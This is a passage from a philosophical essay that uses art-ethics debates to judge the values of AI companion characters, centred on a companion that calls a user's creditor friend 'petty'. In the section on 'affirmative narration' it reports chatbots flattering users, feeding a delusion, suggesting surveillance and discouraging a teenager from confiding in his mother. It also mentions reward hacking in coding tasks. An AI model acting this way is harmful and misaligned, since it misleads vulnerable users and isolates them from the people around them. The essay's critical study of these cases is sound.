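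Patridge accepts this verdict but argues that it does not extend to every response to fiction. Anyone can imagine a crime without approving of it, so the prisoner's fault must be that his enjoyment reveals a belief that there is something worthwhile about rape. That inference is convincing partly because he fantasises about nothing else, and it would be weaker if he had had such a fantasy only once. Sexual role-play also complicates the inference, because people can be aroused by a role they firmly reject outside the game. Patridge therefore offers a nonsexual case, in which a man gets satisfaction from imagining that he beats women for no reason. It is very hard to believe that his attitude to actual women is decent.

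Other cases are much more innocent. Patridge describes Jane, who respects her demanding boss but is amused by the thought of punching him in the nose. Kurt comes home from a monster film and happily imagines rampaging through Seoul. It would be silly to think that Jane favours assault or Kurt favours massacre. Ravasio also observes that the prisoner's case shows only that some attitudes towards imaginary people are open to moral judgement.

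Some philosophers would excuse even the prisoner. Van Gerwen holds that moral failure concerns what people do, so a man who enjoys a violent scene has discovered an ugly desire but has not yet done anything wrong. He adds that people control such fantasies better once they are conscious of them. That may be true of someone surprised by his own reaction to a film, but it is less convincing for someone who seeks out the same pleasure every night.

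The purpose of imagining something immoral seems to matter more than the content. *'It's Just a Story'* (2017) argues that such imagining can be blameworthy when it serves an immoral desire. In *On the Morality of Enjoying Simulated Rape with Robots*, Young (2025) distinguishes enjoying a simulated act as a simulation from enjoying it as a substitute for the real thing, and argues that the distinction applies to robots as well as other media. Two users could produce identical role-play transcripts even if one enjoys the swindler as a well-drawn villain and the other is cheating a fictional clerk as a substitute for cheating a real friend.

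These arguments concern the audience, but there is a deeper objection to judging the works themselves. Clavel-Vázquez (2022), in *On the Ethics of Imagination and Ethical-Aesthetic Value Interaction in Fiction*, argues that fictions only prompt people to imagine things, and people normally keep what they imagine apart from what they believe. A mother who hears a thud and believes her toddler has fallen runs downstairs, but she stays where she is if she merely imagines that a ghost has knocked over the television. On this view, a fiction that invites disgust at an invented character implies nothing about how to feel towards anyone real. Clavel-Vázquez accepts that people sometimes use fictions to spread beliefs, but places the moral fault with those people, or with the society that gives the fiction its force, rather than with the fiction.

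Defenders of ethical criticism can answer that some fictions plainly recommend their attitudes outside the story, as propaganda does. But even if Clavel-Vázquez is right, her argument defends only the swindler, because the companion is talking about a real friend.

### Why philosophers set effects aside

Most writers in the debate follow Gaut in judging a work by its attitudes rather than its effects on people. Devereaux compares judging a novel to judging an action. Betraying a friend's confidence is wrong even if nobody finds out and no harm follows, and a novel can likewise be cruel even if all its readers remain kind. Effects also depend on the audience. Van Gerwen thinks that if someone watched *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer* and then killed a person, we would learn more about him than about the film.

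There are practical reasons too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that claims about effects need empirical research, which philosophers don't usually do, and that claims about harm raise fears of censorship. It adds that those fears need not stop the research, since evidence of harm does not automatically justify a ban. A few philosophers do consider more than a work's attitudes. Clavel-Vázquez names James Harold, Robert Stecker and Ted Nannicelli, who hold that a work's consequences, or how it was made, are sometimes relevant.

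Leaving out effects matters much more when judging an AI character than when judging art. A novel can be excellent even if its readers do what they would have done anyway. Advice is usually meant to help someone decide what to do, so a critic who ignored its effects would be ignoring its purpose. Van Gerwen's defence of the film is also weaker when applied to an AI companion. Unlike a film, a companion responds to one man's resentments and may build on them, so if he ends up hating his friend, his personality does not fully explain it.

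A character might also harm its users without showing any bad attitudes. A companion could be kind, fair to absent friends and available at three in the morning. It might tell a man, correctly, that his friend has a point about the rent money, yet over a year he might stop phoning his friends because talking to the companion is easier. Someone who checked the transcripts for contempt or flattery would find nothing to criticise, although the man would be worse off. It would also be a mistake to look only at effects, because a company could then excuse a contemptuous character by showing that its users still pay their debts.

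A company can also act wrongly in how it makes a character. If it trained the companion on private letters without the writers' permission, the companion's gentle manner would not make up for that. But the company's misconduct would not make the companion's attitude to the unpaid loan any better or worse.

### The told and the telling

In the Living Handbook of Narratology, the literary theorist James Phelan makes a related distinction between four kinds of moral question about stories. The ethics of the told concerns the characters and events, including how the characters treat one another. The ethics of the telling concerns how the story is told and the values implied in the storyteller's relation to the characters and the audience. The other two concern the people who produce a story and the people who receive it.

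In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's struggle between his love for Elizabeth and his low opinion of her family's rank is part of the told. Jane Austen's decision to convey most of the action through Elizabeth's mind, instead of through the richer and more powerful Darcy, is part of the telling. A work can have faults in both. Near the end of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate game of freeing Jim, which dehumanises Jim, and this is a fault in the told. According to Phelan, Mark Twain also signals only approval of Huck's behaviour, which is a fault in the telling.

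Phelan's categories match the five locations only roughly, because he includes some of a plot's signals about right and wrong in the told. But they help us notice technique, which is easy to overlook in a chat. Booth noticed that when a novel stays inside one character's mind, readers tend to sympathise with that character and may overlook serious faults. The man's conversations with his companion have the same form, because the companion knows the friend and the quarrel only through the man's account. The telling already favours the man before the companion gives any verdict, and a fair adviser would try to correct for this by asking how the friend would describe the same events.

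In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Hanna-Riikka Roine, Anne Sigrid Refsum and Jill Walker Rettberg use Phelan's distinction to argue that monitoring a chatbot's output for harmful content is not enough, because some of the harm comes from the telling. They call chatbots' typical manner "affirmative narration". Improvising actors follow the rule of "yes, and" by accepting whatever a partner offers and adding to it, but they also create tension and resist each other. Chatbots tend to validate the user at every turn, which Roine and colleagues call "yes, and yes".

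They describe three mechanisms. The chatbot's replies lead the user to see it as an intelligent and reliable character. The replies also give the user a part in masterplots, which are familiar story templates such as the lone inventor or the AI in love. These roles can isolate the user as well as affirm him.

They use close reading, the detailed interpretation of passages that literary critics practise. They trace how a conversation changes after particular remarks and do not try to explain the software or count how often something happens. In February 2023, for instance, the journalist Kevin Roose talked to Microsoft's Bing chatbot for two hours. The chatbot began by calling itself a search tool. After Roose asked several questions that assumed it had feelings, its replies became emotional and almost childlike. When he wrote that he trusted and liked it, it said it was in love with him.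 It returned to its businesslike style when he asked for help buying a rake.

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, shows most clearly why it matters how something is said. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. When he doubted this because he had not finished high school, it reminded him of Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. When he asked for practical proof, it ran simulations and told him that they could break standard encryption, so he had to warn the world. When the authorities did not respond, it suggested that a security agency was probably watching him. A remark about Faraday's education would pass a content filter, but this one was harmful because ChatGPT used it, at that moment, to talk Brooks out of a sensible doubt.

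The most serious cases come from lawsuits against OpenAI over five people who killed themselves in 2025. According to one complaint, 16-year-old Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he wanted to tell his mother how he felt, and it replied that he would be wise not to for now. Roine and colleagues compare this to grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust partly by turning the child against family and friends. They do not try to decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

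Roine and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits of this evidence. Lawyers chose the excerpts in the complaints to support their clients' cases. Brooks now campaigns for the responsible use of chatbots, and Roine and colleagues think it likely that he selected passages that advance his views. Even a complete transcript of a conversation that ended in disaster would not show how chatbots usually behave, so these cases cannot support the claim that the same mechanisms are present in every conversation with a chatbot. Close reading also cannot establish that chatbots learned to use masterplots because companies train them to hold users' attention. Confirming that would take evidence about the training itself.

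Two details also fit the theory badly. Bing kept declaring its love after Roose tried to change the subject, which doesn't look like affirmation. And another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks out of his delusion by telling him that he had seen how convincingly a language model can produce a false story. Gemini may have answered differently because it had not spent three weeks in the conversation, but its answer still shows that a chatbot can decline to affirm a user's story.

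Affirmative narration is therefore best treated as a description of something chatbots can do. Critics can use it to decide what to look for in ordinary conversations, such as whether a character examines a user's doubts or responds to them with a more exciting plot. Finding out how common affirmative narration is would require transcripts that weren't selected for being dramatic.

### The companion and the swindler

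The companion and the swindler make the same accusation, "Your friend is being petty," and in both stories the friend is only asking for his money. A critic who considered only what is told would have to give both stories the same verdict.

The companion's remark isn't part of a story that could distance the companion from what it says. It expresses contempt for a fair claim and invites the man to feel wronged. This is worse because the companion remembers his troubles and speaks as someone who cares about him, so disbelieving it may feel like doubting a friend. Saying "It sounds as if he seems petty to you" instead would report the man's opinion without endorsing it, but a companion that said this every time and never mentioned the loan would still leave him with a one-sided picture.

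The swindler has contempt for the creditor too, but the role-play need not share it. To find out whether it does, a critic would look at the rest of what the system writes. It may describe the clerk's unease, mention that the creditor is short of money himself, or show the swindler counting his takings afterwards. Details like these invite the user to see through the swindler while enjoying his skill. But if everyone in the story who asks for a debt to be repaid is a grasping fool, and the clerk becomes happy and popular as soon as he stops paying, then even if the speaker is called a villain, the role-play manifests much the same attitude as the companion.

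The user can also remove the difference. Suppose he owes a friend rent money, gives the clerk his own name and the creditor his friend's, and asks for the scene again. The swindler's words are still part of a story, but they are now about a real friend who is fairly owed the money. A good character would probably notice the resemblance and, at some point, step out of the role to ask about it.

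## Whether bad values make a character worse at being what it is

The companion is unfair to the friend, but it might still be a very good companion. A getaway driver does immoral work, but this doesn't make him worse at driving. Since the 1990s, philosophers of art have argued about whether the moral flaws of a novel or film make it worse as art or, like the driver's, have no effect on how good it is. Applying their arguments to an AI character requires replacing "as art" with "as an assistant" or "as a companion", which makes some of the arguments stronger.

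### Four positions and their counterparts

| Position | On a work of art | On an AI character |
|---|---|---|
| **Radical autonomism** | Moral judgements of art make no sense | It makes no sense to call a character's values good or bad |
| **Moderate autonomism** | A work can have moral flaws, but they never make it worse as art | A character can have bad values, but they never make it a worse assistant or companion |
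| **Moderate moralism** | A moral flaw sometimes makes a work worse as art | Bad values sometimes make a character a worse assistant or companion |
| **Ethicism** | A morally bad attitude, where it is artistically relevant, always counts against a work as art to some extent | Bad values, where they are relevant to the role, always count against a character in that role to some extent |

Radical autonomists think that calling a novel wicked is a category mistake, which Ravasio compares to calling the number three smelly. This is hard to believe, because it implies that critics who call a film racist are always talking nonsense. The same view about AI characters is no more plausible, since anyone can recognise contempt in an AI companion's remarks without deciding whether the companion feels anything.

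James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean defended moderate autonomism in 1998. Giovannelli (2021) points out in the International Lexicon of Aesthetics that the word "moderate" is slightly misleading, because the view still makes artistic value fully independent of moral value. Carroll (2016), in *Architecture, Art, and Moderate Moralism*, illustrates the view with the legend of Phalaris, a Sicilian tyrant who roasted criminals inside a bronze bull with openings that turned their screams into beautiful harmonies. A moderate autonomist condemns the bull as a torture chamber but does not rate its sound any lower for that reason.

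Moderate moralism is Carroll's own view. Autonomists say a moral flaw never makes a work worse as art, so a single counterexample would refute them. Berys Gaut's ethicism is bolder, but it concerns what each flaw contributes, not the overall verdict. A great work can have a vile attitude, and a work with admirable attitudes can be uninspired. The lecture notes *Gaut, The Ethical Criticism of Art* give *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as an example of the latter. Gaut also counts insight and emotional power among the things that make art good as art. Kieran (2001), in *In Defence of the Ethical Evaluation of Narrative Art*, observes that autonomists reject this, so they have little reason to accept an argument that depends on it.

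### *American Psycho* and the uptake argument

Carroll argues for moderate moralism from uptake, which means that an audience responds as the work invites it to. His best-known example is Bret Easton Ellis's novel *American Psycho* (1991), about a serial killer who works in finance. The argument runs as follows:

1. A work that invites an emotional response and fails to get it is, to that extent, flawed as art.
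2. *American Psycho* invites readers to enjoy a satire on the greed of the 1980s, with a murderer as its symbol.
3. Presenting such brutal killings as material for satire is a moral mistake.
4. Because of this mistake, morally sensitive readers cannot respond as the novel invites them to.
5. So a moral flaw is part of the reason that the novel is flawed as art.
6. So moral flaws are sometimes artistic flaws.

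Hanson's *Two Dogmas of the Artistic-Ethical Interaction Debate* quotes Carroll as saying that readers of *American Psycho* cannot "get past the gore" to savour the parody. He means readers who try and fail, not prudes who refuse to try. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares them to a driver who presses the accelerator and finds it jammed. Some readers do get past the gore. Johnson's *Does American Psycho Succeed Aesthetically and Morally For The Same Reasons?* accepts Carroll's principle but concludes that the novel succeeds both aesthetically and morally.

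Aristotle noted that pity requires that the sufferer doesn't deserve what happens to him. Carroll imagines a tragedy in which Phalaris tries to push Mother Teresa into the bronze bull, slips, and burns to death himself. The audience would be delighted. The playwright has misjudged what Phalaris deserves, and this moral mistake is also a mistake in designing a tragic hero.

Anderson and Dean object that Carroll has combined two arguments. *American Psycho* is morally flawed, if it is, because it invites readers to share an immoral perspective. It is artistically flawed because readers are unable to respond, which ruins the satire. Both arguments use the immorality of the perspective, but it is not enough to prove either conclusion. A novel could present an immoral perspective without inviting readers to share it, and if it did invite them, they could happily accept.

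Carroll replies that a common reason need not be a sufficient one. A novel usually fails for several reasons, and he needs only that the immoral perspective is central both to why it is bad morally and to why it is bad as art. This answers the objection as Anderson and Dean put it, but autonomists have a better version. Miguel, in *An autonomist view on the ethical criticism of architecture*, argues that an autonomist can accept that immorality causes artistic flaws, because the artistic flaw is still what counts against the work. Kieran gives the example of a gun with so much ornament that it no longer fires properly. The ornament has made it a worse gun, but nobody would conclude that guns should be judged on their ornament. Stear, in *Fatal Prescription*, imagines setting off a motion sensor by dancing the Macarena. The sensor responds to movement, so it doesn't matter that the movement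 was a Macarena. Likewise, a satire fails if readers can't enjoy it, whether the cause is cruelty or clumsy jokes.

A gunsmith would still have a reason to use less ornament. Similarly, a developer has a reason to change a character's bad values if they put users off, however philosophers settle the Macarena example. But the developer loses that reason if users stop minding the values.

### Audiences who do not mind

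Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* (1935), a documentary that glorifies Hitler, seems at first to support Carroll. A decent viewer can admire the camera work but cannot share the film's central vision, so the film's moral flaw limits what it can achieve as art.

Ravasio reports two objections from Gaut. The first is that many of the original viewers of *Triumph of the Will* presumably had no difficulty with a celebration of Hitler. If uptake among actual audiences is the standard, then the film's morality did it no artistic harm with Nazi audiences. Carroll answers that the relevant audience is a morally sensitive one, but Gaut finds no argument for choosing that audience over another. The second objection is that an immoral outlook can increase uptake. Even if works of art generally aim to absorb people, someone might find the film absorbing because its outlook is so warped.

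The philosopher Oliver Conolly raises a further problem for Carroll's appeal to a morally sensitive audience. He argues that such an audience would react badly to every moral flaw, since reacting this way is what makes it morally sensitive. If so, a moral flaw in a work is always an aesthetic flaw, not just sometimes, and Carroll's moderate moralism turns into ethicism.

Gaut's objections are even more damaging when the argument is about AI characters, because companies can measure uptake and train for it, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The man with the unpaid rent may well give his companion a thumbs-up every evening. He feels wronged, as it invites him to feel, and he comes back the next day. Someone who had lent money and never got it back might be repelled by the companion's contempt for creditors, so the company would lose some users. But it could reduce that loss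 by directing the contempt at whomever each user is quarrelling with. The uptake argument would then give no reason to fault the companion unless a fair-minded user's reaction counted for more than the actual users' reactions, and Carroll has not explained why it should.

### Responses that their objects deserve

Gaut's own argument doesn't depend on how audiences react. It concerns merited responses, those that their objects deserve. The lecture notes give the example of someone who is frightened of a harmless victim in a horror film because she resembles a person who once tormented him. His fear is real, but she does not merit it. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Gaut's 1998 essay, the argument has these steps:

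1. A work manifests an attitude by prescribing responses to the events it describes.
2. If those responses are unmerited because they are unethical, the audience has a reason not to respond in that way.
3. Giving the audience such a reason is a failure of the work.
4. The responses that a work prescribes are relevant to its value as art.
5. So the failure is an artistic one.
6. So manifesting a morally bad attitude is an artistic defect.

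There is a parallel argument that good attitudes make a work better as art. On this account, *Triumph of the Will* is worse as art because it invites people to admire Hitler, even if everyone who sees it does admire him.

The fourth step is more contestable than it looks. *The merited response argument and artistic categories* contends that the argument relies on a criterion of artistic relevance that autonomists would not accept. Kieran thinks the argument counts too many moral flaws as artistic flaws. If a thriller's likeable hero is casually anti-Semitic, readers have a reason to like him less, so ethicism implies that the thriller is worse as art, even if his anti-Semitism plays no part in the plot. Kieran finds it hard to see why such an incidental detail should matter. Homer and the Icelandic sagas invite admiration for heroic virtues that leave little room for mercy. Many readers who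 reject those virtues can imagine admiring them, and think better of the works for making that possible. Kieran therefore proposes that what matters is whether a work makes its moral outlook intelligible to suitably sensitive readers, rather than whether the outlook is right.

A man who asks his companion what to do about the rent money needs more than an outlook he can understand. The view that an understandable outlook is enough is therefore attractive when applied to sagas but not to advice.

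### Jokes that are funny and wrong

Daniel Jacobson's 1997 essay "In Praise of Immoral Art" makes the best-known criticism of Gaut's argument, which is that it equivocates on "merited". A response may be unmerited because it would be wrong to have it, or because its object lacks the quality that the response suits. The first can be true without the second. If the vicar's trousers fall down at a funeral, the mourners have an excellent reason not to be amused, but the sight is still funny. The second step of Gaut's argument concerns responses that are wrong to have, but the third is plausible only for responses that don't suit their objects, as when a horror film isn't scary. Philosophers call an inference from "it would be wrong to be amused" to "it isn't funny" a moralistic fallacy.

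Carroll makes a similar point as a dilemma. If "unmerited" means that a joke does not warrant amusement, some immoral jokes do merit it, because they are well made. If it includes "morally unmerited", Gaut has assumed what he set out to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a morally ideal audience wouldn't find a racist joke amusing. That may be true, but it could reflect the audience's virtue more than any weakness in the joke.

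Gaut (1998), in *Just Joking*, separates laughter from amusement. It may be wrong to laugh at a clumsy man with a fragile ego, but all right to be amused by him. Gaut also argues that a joke is funny if it merits amusement, not simply if it makes people laugh. The Romans may have been amused to see animals tear slaves apart, but it was not funny. He holds that a vicious attitude makes a joke less funny but doesn't always ruin it, since a bigot's joke can still contain a clever pun.

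Gaut also has to explain jokes that seem funnier for being cruel. When Geoffrey Howe attacked the British politician Denis Healey in the House of Commons, Healey said the attack was "like being savaged by a dead sheep". According to Gaut, people enjoy the remark's accuracy, not its viciousness, and Howe could take it. If the remark had deeply wounded him, it would have been unjust and its humour flawed.

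Gaut explains convincingly why the remark is funny, but his claim about a wounded Howe is unconvincing. If Howe had been a sensitive man, Healey would have had a good reason to keep the comparison to himself, but it would have been no less apt. When Gaut turns to racist and sexist jokes, he says that "we can dig in our heels" and insist that their humour is flawed, which states his position fairly but offers little argument against Jacobson.

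Some of Jacobson's later critics distinguish the harm that being amused might do from the cruelty of the joke itself. They argue that someone who pays attention to the cruelty can be right to find the joke less funny. Many people do experience cruel jokes this way, but Jacobson could reply that disgust has stopped them from being amused, as a toothache might.

Gaut's more successful reply, from his 2007 book *Art, Emotion, and Ethics*, concerns other emotions. Anger and indignation involve the thought that somebody has done wrong. If nobody has, the anger doesn't suit its object, and that conclusion doesn't depend on an unstated moral verdict. Gaut extends the point to pity, fear and excitement, because a man being justly punished may not deserve anyone's fear for him. Stear, a critic of ethicism, agrees that moral facts about the object can affect whether these responses are merited. But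 Gaut has to make the argument separately for each emotion, and amusement is among the hardest cases.

Stear finds a different ambiguity, in the word "prescribe". A work can prescribe a response by trying to elicit it towards what the work depicts, or by endorsing it towards real things of the same kind. A horror comedy tries to make people laugh at a beheading without recommending that they laugh at real ones, so it need not manifest a bad attitude. Endorsing a response seems not to affect whether it is merited. If Steven Spielberg had made *Jaws* to persuade people to exterminate great white sharks, that would be a good reason to condemn the film, but the shark on the screen would be just as frightening.

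Stear therefore concludes that the moral half of Gaut's argument depends on endorsing and the artistic half on eliciting. The argument can succeed only if "prescribe" means both, and then it shows only that two flaws occur together. A dull pamphlet advocating genocide would also have a moral flaw and an aesthetic one, but its dullness would not be a moral matter. Stear concludes only that this argument fails to support ethicism, not that ethicism is false.

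### Excellent at the job, with bad values

Moderate autonomists would say that an AI character can be excellent at its job and still have bad values. For many jobs this is plausible. An assistant that despises people who ask for refunds can still write a correct spreadsheet formula. Its contempt is as incidental to the spreadsheet as the hero's anti-Semitism is to Kieran's thriller.

An autonomist can even accept the awkward evidence from Anthropic's experiment with cheating on coding tasks, which showed that bad values acquired in one job can spoil the work in another. This is the same kind of case as the ornament on the gun. The evidence gives developers a strong practical reason to care about values, but it doesn't make good values part of what it is to write good code.

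Bad values do seem to make an adviser worse at advising. Hanson observes that Carroll and Gaut both argue indirectly, through some other property such as uptake or merit, and thinks philosophers have neglected a more direct approach. In debates about whether originality or insight makes art better, philosophers often appeal to the terms critics use to praise and blame works. The same approach works quite well for advisers. People who say that a referee favours the home side mean that he is a bad referee, not that he is an excellent referee with a separate moral flaw. Similarly, calling someone who gives advice about quarrels "one-sided" criticises them as an adviser. Ordinary usage can be confused, so this is not a proof, but the autonomist has to explain why an AI adviser should be an exception.

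Architecture offers a closer parallel than novels because buildings, like AI characters, serve practical purposes. *The Ethical Criticism of Architecture* argues that a building's ethical flaws can sometimes make it worse as architecture. In 2016, Carroll imagined a President Trump who builds himself a golden palace to win admiration. Many people would be too disgusted by the waste to admire it. Carroll contrasted the palace with a building that has a large carbon footprint. The footprint may be a serious moral fault, but unlike the palace's gold, it is not part of how the building appeals to people.

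A critic can use this contrast to sort the faults of an AI character. If a company trained the companion on private letters without permission, that fault is like the carbon footprint. The companion's contempt for the friend is like the gold, because it is part of what the companion offers the man, who feels supported when it sides with him so warmly.

### Trust and admiration compared with amusement

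None of these philosophers applies the merited response argument to AI characters. A critic could do so by asking which response a character invites, and what would have to be true for that response to be merited, before deciding whether bad values make the character worse in its role. The argument should be stronger where those conditions are partly moral, as they are for trust and admiration, and weaker for amusement, which may have no moral conditions.

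Trust has moral conditions when the matter entrusted is a moral one. Trust in other matters may not require good values. Drivers trust a satnav, which has no values, and a gangster can reasonably trust a loyal, discreet and corrupt lawyer to keep him out of prison. But if the gangster asked whether one of his crimes was wrong, the lawyer's corruption would be a good reason to ignore the answer. The man trusts his companion to tell him whether his friend is being unreasonable, and the companion cannot merit that trust if it gives no weight to what the friend is owed.

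The autonomist can use the Macarena example again here. He will say the companion is a bad adviser because it gives wrong answers, and that it would be equally bad if a software bug caused them. For most subjects that is correct. A character that gives the wrong boiling point for water is unreliable, whatever its motives. But the man is asking who is being unfair. Getting this right means giving each person's claim its due weight, and a critic who calls the companion unfair is saying that it has a settled tendency not to do this. There is no separate, non-moral failing behind the unfairness that could explain the bad advice instead. A bug that produced the same tendency in every conversation would have given the companion the same bad values by accident.

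Stear's objection is also much weaker when applied to the companion. Fiction can elicit a response without endorsing it because the audience responds to invented people and may or may not carry the response over to real ones. When the companion calls the friend petty, it invites contempt for a real man, so it cannot elicit the contempt without endorsing it. The same fact explains both the moral flaw and the failure as advice. The friend only wants back the money he lent, so his claim is fair, and contempt for him is both unjust and undeserved.

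Admiration needs a similar qualification, since a burglar's skill can merit it, and so can the companion's memory or turn of phrase. But a character that presents itself as wise or kind invites admiration for its good judgement and good will, and it does not merit that admiration if it is habitually unfair. The moral condition is most obvious when the companion invites the man to feel wronged by his friend, because that response is merited only if the friend has wronged him.

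Amusement is a useful comparison. Suppose the companion jokes that the friend will soon be charging for hugs, with a discount for prompt payment. The joke is unfair to the friend, and a decent person might feel bad about enjoying it, but it could still be quite funny. If the companion's only purpose were to make the man laugh, the joke's unfairness would be a weak reason to call the companion a bad comedian. Gaut would disagree, but his best replies to Jacobson are not about amusement.

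But a joke can invite more than amusement. If the man laughs and then feels better about not paying, the companion may have invited him to trust a verdict by making it funny. A critic could check by asking the companion directly, a few messages later, whether he should pay. If it says that of course he should, the joke probably invited only amusement.

### What this means for the unpaid loan

On this test, the companion's attitude to the loan makes it a worse companion if it invites trust, which it clearly does, since it talks to the man as a confidant. A critic therefore need not first decide whether a companion should be pleasant company or something closer to a good friend, because this one acts as a friend and fails by that standard.

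Gaut's principle concerns only what each flaw contributes, so a companion with this attitude might still be good overall if it is patient, perceptive, funny, and fair about most other things. A fair companion that bored the man would also be a poor one. But taking a friend's side fairly is a large part of what people want from a confidant, and if a companion invites its user to confide in it about everything, its values matter on almost every moral subject. Something close to ethicism seems right for such a character. For an assistant that only fixes spreadsheets, Carroll's "sometimes" probably overstates how often bad values make it worse.

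The company might reply that its customers don't want fairness. Suppose it renamed the companion Yes-Man and advertised it as a character that agrees with everything. If users treated Yes-Man as a joke, it would invite amusement rather than trust. Its bad verdicts might still be morally bad, but they would not make it a worse Yes-Man. But if, under the new name, the character still remembered the man's troubles and told him in the same warm voice what it really thought of his friend, it would still be inviting his trust, and he could reasonably complain that it did not deserve that trust.

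The swindler in the role-play also invites trust, but only from the clerk. He would be a worse villain if he lied badly, but his contempt for creditors is not a flaw in that role.

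## When a morally flawed character is valuable because of its flaw

The swindler in the role-play is a villain, but having a villain doesn't make a story morally flawed. Immoralism holds that a moral flaw in the work itself, such as an invitation to admire someone who deserves contempt, sometimes makes the work better as art. Harold (2008), in *Immoralism and the Valence Constraint*, points out that moralists of every kind assume that a moral flaw can only lower a work's aesthetic value, if it affects it at all, and that a moral merit can only raise it. Harold calls this the valence constraint. Immoralists reject this constraint, though they can agree with Carroll that moral flaws sometimes spoil novels.

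If immoralists are right that a moral flaw can make an artwork better, a moral flaw may also make some AI characters better. Many users choose to talk to characters who are gangsters, tyrants or possessive boyfriends, and would probably find better-behaved ones boring.

### A poem that nobody could correct

In "In Praise of Immoral Art", Jacobson discusses the Emily Dickinson poem that begins "Tell all the Truth but tell it slant". Suppose the poem's attitude to honesty is immoral. Jacobson holds that this attitude is an aesthetic flaw only if changing it would improve the poem. But a poem that recommended strict truthfulness would be a different poem, so the attitude can't be an aesthetic flaw in this one. Since it clearly matters to the poem's aesthetic character, the remaining possibility is that it makes the poem better.

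Harold replies by imagining a poem made entirely of clichés. Replacing them would produce a new and probably much better poem, yet the clichés are obviously flaws. Jacobson's test would excuse any fault that runs through a whole work. It would also excuse the companion that calls the friend petty, because a fair-minded version would arguably be a different character.

Caricature is a more promising example. According to Ravasio, Jacobson thinks a cartoon can make people feel scorn that its target doesn't deserve, and can do this so well that it overrides their scruples. Kieran (2005), in *Art and Morality*, says something similar about George Grosz, who drew everyone as sly, greedy and lecherous. His drawings were unfair to humanity, but their unfairness helped the satire. But viewers may discount a caricature's unfairness as they discount its exaggerated noses, and if they do, it is doubtful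 that the unfairness is a moral flaw.

### What *Man Bites Dog* teaches

Kieran's own version, cognitive immoralism, is the view that an immoral work can be better as art because of what it teaches. He thinks people need some experience of the bad to understand the good, so someone who has never known betrayal may not fully appreciate friendship. Knowing that some people enjoy violence is also different from discovering that you could enjoy it yourself, which art allows people to do without hurting anyone.

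His best-known example is *Man Bites Dog* (1992), a Belgian film in the form of a documentary. A camera crew follows a serial killer who is funny, loves his girlfriend and chats about the practical difficulties of getting rid of bodies. Audiences laugh. Then the crew joins in a brutal rape, and the laughter stops. *Matthew Kieran, Art, Morality and Ethics*, a teaching outline of one of Kieran's essays, presents an argument that runs roughly as follows:

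1. The film gets viewers to laugh at extreme violence, which would not merit laughter in real life.
2. The rape scene makes them notice how easily the film drew them in, and that they may be complicit in things they condemn.
3. They could not have learned this about themselves in the same way if they hadn't laughed.
4. Insight that a work conveys by artistic means makes it better as art.
5. So the film is better as art partly because it invited an immoral response.

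Eaton, the critic of Titian's *Rape of Europa*, defends a different form of immoralism and objects that the film only seems immoral. It ends by condemning the laughter it invited, so its overall attitude is good. A moralist could therefore praise it without changing their view.

Kieran's discussion of the painter Francis Bacon avoids this objection. Bacon's *Three Studies for Figures at the Base of a Crucifixion* (1944) shows blind, howling creatures that are partly human. Kieran thinks Bacon's work depicts people as diseased meat and invites viewers to accept this as their lot, and nothing in the paintings counters this view. He considers the view false and morally pernicious. But he also thinks that most people have moods in which the world looks like that, and that Bacon makes them recognise how they could come to believe it.

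Harold objects that if a work gives people a deeper understanding of cruelty or friendship, that understanding is morally as well as artistically valuable. He sees no good reason for Kieran to count it only towards the work's artistic value. This objection applies to Bacon too. *不道徳主義再考* (2024), a Japanese study whose title means "Immoralism Reconsidered", similarly argues that Kieran's examples are improved by their moral insight rather than their moral flaws.

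Kieran answers that a good result doesn't justify the means, since a teacher who canes a boy for his own good may still act wrongly. Harold replies that caning injures a child, whereas laughing at an invented murder harms nobody. Harold seems right about *Man Bites Dog*, but his reply is weaker when someone's enjoyment reveals a bad attitude towards real people, as in Patridge's example of a man who likes to imagine beating women. That man might learn something from his fantasies, but they would still count against him. So Kieran can separate the lesson from the means in some cases, although few people would want to defend works that appeal to such a man.

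Harold also distinguishes works that invite reflection from works that merely occasion it. In Quentin Tarantino's *Reservoir Dogs*, a gangster tortures a policeman, and the film invites amusement. Harold enjoys the scene and is then disgusted with himself, but he thinks nothing in the film invites that disgust. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, a mother kills her child to keep her from slavery, and readers can't make sense of the novel without weighing what she did. This distinction matters for AI characters because almost anything, including a very bad chatbot, can occasion reflection.

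### Tony Soprano and imaginative resistance

Eaton (2012) begins *Robust Immoralism* by admitting that she misses Tony Soprano, the mob boss in the television series *The Sopranos*. He "feels like an old friend" to her, although he is a murderer, a thief and a bigot. She calls such a character a rough hero, someone with deep moral flaws whom a work still presents as likeable and even admirable. The phrase comes from David Hume. He thought that readers take no interest in the fortunes of such heroes, so a poem suffers when it fails to condemn vicious conduct.

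Hume's remark is related to what philosophers now call imaginative resistance, people's reluctance to accept, even in fiction, a moral view they reject. Readers will readily imagine a talking wolf, but most won't imagine that the wolf's owner was right to drown a child for being plain, even if the narrator says so.

A man like Tony would normally provoke the same reluctance. Eaton argues that *The Sopranos* does provoke it, then partly overcomes it by making him sympathetic. Viewers feel drawn to him and repelled by him, and sustaining both feelings is an artistic achievement. That achievement depends on the series' moral flaw of presenting a repulsive man as likeable and admirable. Unlike Kieran's argument about *Man Bites Dog*, Eaton's doesn't require viewers to eventually learn a lesson.

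A critic can question whether there is a moral flaw here. If the series keeps reminding viewers how dreadful Tony is, its attitude to him is mixed, which may be quite accurate for a charming murderer. If it stopped, it would endorse him more clearly but lose the tension that Eaton admires. Veldran (2022), in *Pulling for Moralism*, defends moralism along related lines, drawing on Robert Stecker's work to argue that a clash with people's moral intuitions can be a moral merit because it may improve those intuitions. *Immoral Artistry?* argues that immoralists have mostly failed to show convincingly how immorality can make art better. It treats Eaton as the main exception but also criticises her, through a close discussion of *The Sopranos* and *The Wire*.

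Eaton can answer that part of a mixed attitude may still be bad. The series invites some admiration for Tony that he doesn't merit, however often it also shows his victims. That is enough for her argument, provided the admiration is for Tony himself and not just for his jokes or his nerve.

### Would the work be worse without the flaw?

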